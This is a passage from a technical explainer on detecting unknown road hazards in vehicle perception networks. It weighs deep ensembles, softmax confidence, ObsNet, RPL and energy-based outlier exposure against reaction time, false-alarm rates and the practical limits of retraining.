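The reply is more convincing for changes in appearance than for unknown objects. An adapted network can still assign only the existing classes. An ensemble can indicate uncertainty, but its members were trained on the same photographs and can make the same mistake with high confidence. On the 100 real hazard photographs of RoadAnomaly21, Deep Ensembles had an AUPR of 17.7 percent and wrongly flagged 91.1 percent of ordinary pixels at 95 percent recall. Even a single network's softmax confidence did better on both measures, and ObsNet, which was trained on deliberately induced errors, did far better.

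Training can prepare a detector to flag objects that nobody foresaw, because the armchairs and zebras in its training images stand in for unexpected objects in general. In unusual weather, recognizing an object correctly is better than raising an alarm, because a pedestrian in an ash cloud should still be labeled as a pedestrian.

### Which to use, and how to combine them

How quickly a hazard develops matters more than how fast a method runs. Fog and dusk develop over minutes, so a vehicle with spare computing capacity can adapt to them in the background. A car travelling at 50 km/h has about two seconds to detect and brake for a crate that comes into view 30 metres ahead. Only a check that finishes within a frame or two is useful in that case, which rules out diffusion-based restoration and probably regeneration, and favours a network already prepared through training.

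For conditions that a developer can foresee and describe, such as night, snow or spray, training on generated images is usually the better choice if tests on real photographs confirm the gain. It is less attractive when retraining is difficult, for example because a supplier has no access to the network's weights or because a small change requires a full round of safety tests. Restoration or an external detector leaves the original network unchanged, but the engineer still has to test the combined system.

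An uncertainty estimate helps only if the vehicle can respond to it safely. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement and wait for an operator, so it can tolerate many false alarms and a slow ensemble. A car in fast traffic has no equally safe response, and braking for every doubtful pixel would be dangerous. The car therefore benefits more from correct labels than from warnings that the labels might be wrong.

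Trained one-pass detectors combine the two approaches. Before deployment, outlier exposure trains the network to give unknown objects a low energy. On the road, one pass produces 19 class scores for each pixel. The highest score determines the label, and the energy computed from the same scores flags unknown objects. Computing the energy for a two-megapixel frame takes about 40 million exponentials, far less work than the 161 billion operations counted for pix2pixHD. RPL works in nearly the same way but adds a small module. ObsNet trained on Robusta's images needs somewhat more computation because its observer is a second network that runs alongside the first, although Hariat and colleagues describe it as needing a single pass.

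Such a detector could also trigger a slower check. The vehicle could slow down at the first alarm and use the extra time to run an ensemble on the suspicious region, much as the walking robot adapts only after a change of scene. This would work only if alarms were rare. Even RPL with DiffEEL wrongly flagged nearly half of the ordinary pixels in bad weather at 95 percent recall, so the slower check would run almost all the time in fog or snow.
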